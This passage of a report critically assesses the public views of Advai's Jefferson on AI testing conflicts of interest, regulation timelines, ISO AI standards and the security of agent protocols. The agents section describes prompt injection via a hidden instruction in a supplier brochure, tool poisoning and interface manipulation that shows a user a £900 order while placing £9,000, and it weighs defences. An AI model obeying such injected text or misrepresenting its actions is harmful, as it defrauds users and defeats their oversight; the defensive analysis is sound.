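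The data science contract creates a more specific difficulty, because Advai could help build a prototype for DAIC and then test it, or advise on a supplier whose product competes with that prototype. EPCC also describes Advai as working with "safety-conscious AI companies", any of which might enter a model in the Arena. Automatic scoring helps by preventing anyone at Advai from arbitrarily marking down a rival's model, but choosing the tests still takes judgement, and that choice can change the result, as it did for DETR.

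Finance raises a similar question. In AI Live Testing the regulator pays Advai, which is better than having each bank pay for a favourable opinion. But Advai announced that it would "shape best practices" through the programme, and it also sells assurance to financial firms, so it could help write the advice and then sell the means of following it. A conflicts assessment is appropriate here, and a later notice for the contract, the FCA's *AI Live Testing Support*, includes an entry for one.

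Testing by the ministry itself can also involve a conflict of interest, when an official's programme depends on the model passing. Karner and colleagues found that some officials thought in-house work also needed outside review. Outside firms can bring methods the ministry has not tried. CSIS recommends that the ministry buy testing, validation and monitoring directly from accredited companies, under contracts separate from the contract for the AI system.

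One official described to Karner and colleagues an arrangement that would go further, in which the government would set the criteria and thresholds, outside companies would test against them, and the government would then check the system itself or hire someone else to. In the Arena, a second tester could repeat a sample of Advai's tests and add some that Advai had not chosen.

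## What does Jefferson say about AI risk, and how well has it held up?

Jefferson mostly addresses organisations that want to use AI but are nervous about it, which are also the clients Advai wants. His public views come from the July 2023 talk in London, a podcast in January 2025 and four articles on Advai's website between June and October 2025. Much of what he says is general advice that few people would dispute. But readers can check his dated forecast, his descriptions of publicly available standards and his comparison of AI agents with the early internet.

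### Regulation as business as usual

In the 2023 talk, Jefferson argued that an accurate system can still be a bad one to deploy because it may break a rule, receive data unlike anything in its training or provoke a public backlash. According to Carruthers, he said data scientists often build a great system but then struggle to get it approved, because the managers who must sign it off lack the information to judge it.

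He advised teams to follow the principles behind regulation without waiting for the rules. He listed risk management, reliability, accountability, security and human-centricity (attention to how a system affects people). According to Seldon, the EU was writing one law for all sectors, while the UK was working field by field and the US state by state. A company selling in all three places would face different authorities, but each would probably ask what data went into the system, how it fails and who is responsible for it. A team that records this as it builds has much of the evidence ready for them.

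An audience member asked how to do all this without slowing development. Jefferson said model builders could track a few extra measures, and people who collect data could log where it came from and how it changed. He also recommended "cards", short documents that describe a model, its data and its intended use. Suppose a shop estimates customers' ages with a camera at the till, and someone moves the camera to the door. The card would show that the model is now working in conditions its builders never planned for.

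This is good advice and easy to follow, but principles don't set thresholds. Two lenders could find that their models wrongly reject women slightly more often than men. One might launch its model and the other withdraw it, and both could say they had acted responsibly. Someone still has to decide how large a gap is too large, and much of regulation exists to do that.

Jefferson expected the rules to settle fairly soon. He said that by 2025–26 it would "likely be business as usual", especially for high-risk uses and in sectors that already had a regulator. He was partly right about the EU, whose AI Act began to apply in stages in 2025. But he was wrong about high-risk uses, one of the two areas where he was most confident. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, and an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to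 The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Jefferson hedged his prediction with "likely" and made it before the EU had agreed on the final text. Finance is further along because banks already answer to a regulator. But in late 2025 the FCA was still working out how to evaluate AI, with Advai's help, so the routine he predicted was not yet in place even there.

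His advice has held up better than his forecast. A team that kept good records for a 2026 deadline can still use them to find faults and will need them when the duties do apply, though a manager who paid for the work only because of the deadline has more reason to object.

### What the standards cover

Two years later, Jefferson put more weight on voluntary standards. In *Welcome to the AI Standards Revolution*, Jefferson (2025) argued that a group of new documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would help turn AI testing from a compliance burden into a competitive advantage. His account of the documents is broadly correct but has some errors.

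Jefferson describes ISO/IEC 42001 accurately. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. ISO calls it the first international standard of its kind.

Jefferson is wrong about ISO/IEC 42005. He calls it the first international standard specifically for AI management systems, but that is ISO/IEC 42001. He also says 42005 "requires" organisations to understand the harms their systems might cause. ISO (2025) describes it as guidance on impact assessments, which examine how an AI system may affect individuals, groups or society. Companies can choose whether to follow guidance, which matters to anyone deciding what to spend.

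ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what a body needs in order to audit and certify other organisations against 42001. Jefferson describes its purpose correctly, although he wrote on 23 June that the standard had come out that month and ISO (2025) dates it to July. More importantly, he refers to "bodies like Advai that audit and certify" these management systems, but mentions no accreditation that Advai holds. The standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers, which bar them from also selling consultancy on management systems. Advai sells advice on how to deploy AI in line with regulations, so it might have to stop selling some of that advice to become a certifier.

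Certifying a management system is also different from testing a model. A company could have clear procedures, a named person in charge and complete records, and still own a detector that misses lorries in fog. Good procedures make it more likely that someone will notice the problem. A buyer can learn from a 42001 certificate how the company manages AI, but would need separate test results to know whether the detector works.

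The fourth document, on red teaming, is closer to Advai's business. Jefferson's summary closely follows the published scope, which covers how to identify risks and attack vectors (the routes an attacker could use) and how to plan and carry out the tests. He called it a draft framework, but in April 2025 it was only at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute. A companion document, an overview of AI testing, moved faster and became valid on 3 November 2025, according to EVS's *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025), an Estonian listing. The overview applies existing software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on a system's risks.

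Jefferson's commercial argument is that organisations with good evidence about their systems will earn the trust of customers and regulators. That could well happen where two products are otherwise similar. But buyers have to ask for the evidence and be able to judge its quality, and Karner and colleagues found that defence buyers struggle with this. Jefferson gives no example of a company that won business because of a standard. His article ends by inviting readers to contact Advai for a demonstration.

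His main example is the "Supercharged Sandbox", in which the FCA and the chipmaker NVIDIA let financial firms experiment with AI. He says it shows how firms can put the ISO standards into practice, but offers no evidence that the FCA based the sandbox on them. He also welcomed the EU's plans to simplify the AI Act. His reference list includes a Politico headline about a possible delay to the rules, but the article itself covers only simplification. A delay complicates his argument. Without a legal deadline some firms will put off testing, though others may turn to voluntary standards because the law is late.

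### Agents and the protocols that connect them

Jefferson's most urgent warning is about AI agents, which take actions through software tools, often over many steps and without approval of each. Jefferson (2025), in *The Agentic Stack*, describes three protocols, or shared rules for exchanging information, that make agents easier to connect. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy chairs:

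- The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects the agent to tools and data, such as the firm's budget and email.
- AG-UI governs how the agent and its user interact on screen. The agent could put up a form with three chairs to choose from, and change it when the manager asks for armrests.
- A2A, which Google started, lets agents find and deal with each other, so the manager's agent could ask a supplier's agent for a quote.

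MCP is appealing because it reduces the number of connections needed between applications and tools. If M applications each need their own connection to N tools, the total is M × N. A common standard reduces this to M + N, because each application and each tool needs only one connection. For 10 applications and 20 tools, that is 30 connections instead of 200. Jefferson also reports that the payments company Block used MCP to cut the time its staff spent on routine tasks by 50 to 75 per cent, a figure that comes from Block.

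He names three dangers. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, so a supplier's brochure might contain an instruction to ignore cheaper chairs. In tool poisoning, a rogue service poses as a legitimate one, such as a price-comparison tool that copies the firm's data. Interface manipulation falsifies what the user sees, so the manager might approve an order for £900 while the agent places one for £9,000.

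Jefferson had discussed the first of these with Matt Sutton in January 2025, in *Indirect prompt injection*, an episode of The Aye Aye AI Podcast. The episode was about systems that search an organisation's emails and documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can send the organisation an email can try to influence the answers. According to the episode summary, the guests recommended data hygiene, user training and technical safeguards. The summary doesn't separate Jefferson's views from Sutton's.

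Others share his concern about the protocols. Higgins (2025), in *How protocols turn agentic AI into a game of telephone*, quotes Petros Efstathopoulos of the security organisation RSAC: "The protocol is there just to create the connection." In the chair example, A2A can deliver the supplier's quote correctly even if no one has checked that it is honest.

### Is this the 1990s again?

Jefferson compares the rush to deploy AI agents with the early internet, when companies built systems before working out how to secure them. He says threats then relied "to a significant extent" on people to spread, while AI threats could spread on their own, faster than anyone could intervene.

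The history supports Jefferson's claim less than he suggests. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine without anyone having to open anything. It exploited flaws in common network software and guessed weak passwords. By a common estimate it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Attacks that spread at machine speed are older than the web. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable machines in the world in about ten minutes. Jefferson does qualify his claim with "significant extent", and some attacks did depend on people. The Melissa virus of 1999, for example, needed them to open a Word document.

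Adaptability would be a better contrast. Those worms had a fixed set of attacks, and administrators could stop them by patching the flaws they used. Jefferson points out that Google's AI has found previously unknown flaws in software, and he worries that attackers could use such systems to exploit flaws faster than people can patch them. An agent that could look for a new way in after each patch would be a new kind of problem, and a worse one than a fast worm.

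His other historical example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the commands and the user's text to the database separately. But David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the National Cyber Security Centre, that current language models enforce no such boundary between instructions and data. CyberScoop reported the agency's conclusion under the headline *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection*. "Build first, secure later" was a harmful policy for websites, but they could be fixed later. There may never be a complete fix for agents, which strengthens Jefferson's warning but makes his remedies less sufficient.

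The remedies vary in how well they fit the dangers:

- **Zero trust** means checking every connection, even between a company's own agents. It should help against rogue tools. It does less against prompt injection, because a deceived agent is still the genuine agent with valid credentials.
- **Privacy-enhancing technologies** protect data when organisations share it, but won't stop an agent from obeying a forged instruction.
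- **Scenario-based testing and phased rollouts** can reveal problems while the possible damage is small. Testing is also what Advai sells.
- **Observability**, meaning logs and audit trails, helps people work out what went wrong. By Jefferson's own account they may be too slow to stop it.

He also encourages companies to help write the standards, which is worthwhile but slow. The most useful idea is "accountable scopes", which he mentions only briefly. If the chair-buying agent can't spend more than £1,000, the £9,000 order fails even if someone has completely fooled the agent or the manager.

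### Trust and human oversight

Jefferson (2025) returned to the subject in October, in *Open Agentic Protocols*, with more enthusiasm for agents. He expects companies to adopt them partly because a process made of small specialist agents is easier to check than a single black box. This is reasonable, but small errors add up. If ten agents work in sequence and each is right 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain is right only about 90 per cent of the time, assuming errors are independent and nothing catches them. Splitting up the work helps if a person or program checks the steps.

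The article's appendix also shows how unsettled the field was. It has fourteen entries, and two protocols, one from IBM and one from Stripe and OpenAI, share the initials ACP. MCP eliminates fewer connections if every supplier prefers a different standard. Jefferson lists fragmentation as a risk and warns that new payment protocols could expose real financial systems to untested agents.

Jefferson asks whether agents perform at least as well as existing systems, whether they provide value, how people can trust them, and what model for human intervention and oversight is effective. His answer on trust is to test agents continuously, before and during deployment. On oversight, he says only that organisations should use simulated environments to find where it "adds value".

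Jefferson doesn't propose a rule for choosing which actions a person must approve, which is the hardest part. Requiring approval for every action would use up most of the time saved, and someone who gets 200 requests a day will probably start clicking "yes" without reading them. A company could instead require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as paying a new supplier. Jefferson's tests could help find those actions.

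### AI and human thinking

People also have to be able to judge what they are approving. Jefferson (2025) worries in *The Impact of AI Usage on Cognition* that this ability may weaken with disuse. He draws mainly on *Protecting Human Cognition in the Age of AI*, a research review by Singh and colleagues. They argue that learners who take answers from AI can skip the "productive struggle" that helps people understand a subject. They suggest giving learners less AI help in the early stages and prompting them to reflect.

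Jefferson's supporting evidence is weaker. He cites a BBC study in which more than half of chatbots' news summaries had significant problems, then says that just over half of pupils struggled to tell whether "this content" was true. These appear to be two separate pieces of research, and neither shows that using AI made anyone worse at thinking. Jefferson says only that critical skills "may atrophy", and he acknowledges that pupils also reported benefits.

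Jefferson recommends adding friction, such as prompting users to consider what evidence supports the AI's claim. This could make people too suspicious, leading them to reject good answers. Jefferson discusses only the problem of relying on AI too much, whereas Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju of Delft University of Technology, guests on The Aye Aye AI Podcast in February 2025, studied a way of training users to avoid relying on it either too much or too little.

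### Weapons and catastrophe

Jefferson takes no position on autonomous weapons in the 2023 talk or the four articles, although his company's first customer was the Ministry of Defence. His questions about human oversight concern AI agents used in business. An April 2026 copy of Advai's journal has no article with autonomous weapons in the title, and nothing by him after October 2025.

He also doesn't say in these works whether advanced AI could threaten humanity as a whole. When he uses the word "catastrophic" in the July 2025 article, he is describing security breaches, governance failures and disruption that spreads between systems. The podcast's hosts asked their February guests how likely an AI apocalypse was. The published notes for Jefferson's episode list a "lightning round" of quick questions but don't include the questions.

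He came closest to the subject in the 2023 talk, in a mistaken remark about OpenAI's Superalignment project. According to Carruthers's edited write-up, Jefferson said OpenAI launched the project in response to Italy blocking ChatGPT that spring over data protection. But Italy let ChatGPT return in April, after OpenAI made changes to privacy and age checks, and OpenAI didn't announce Superalignment until July. The project's purpose was to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people.
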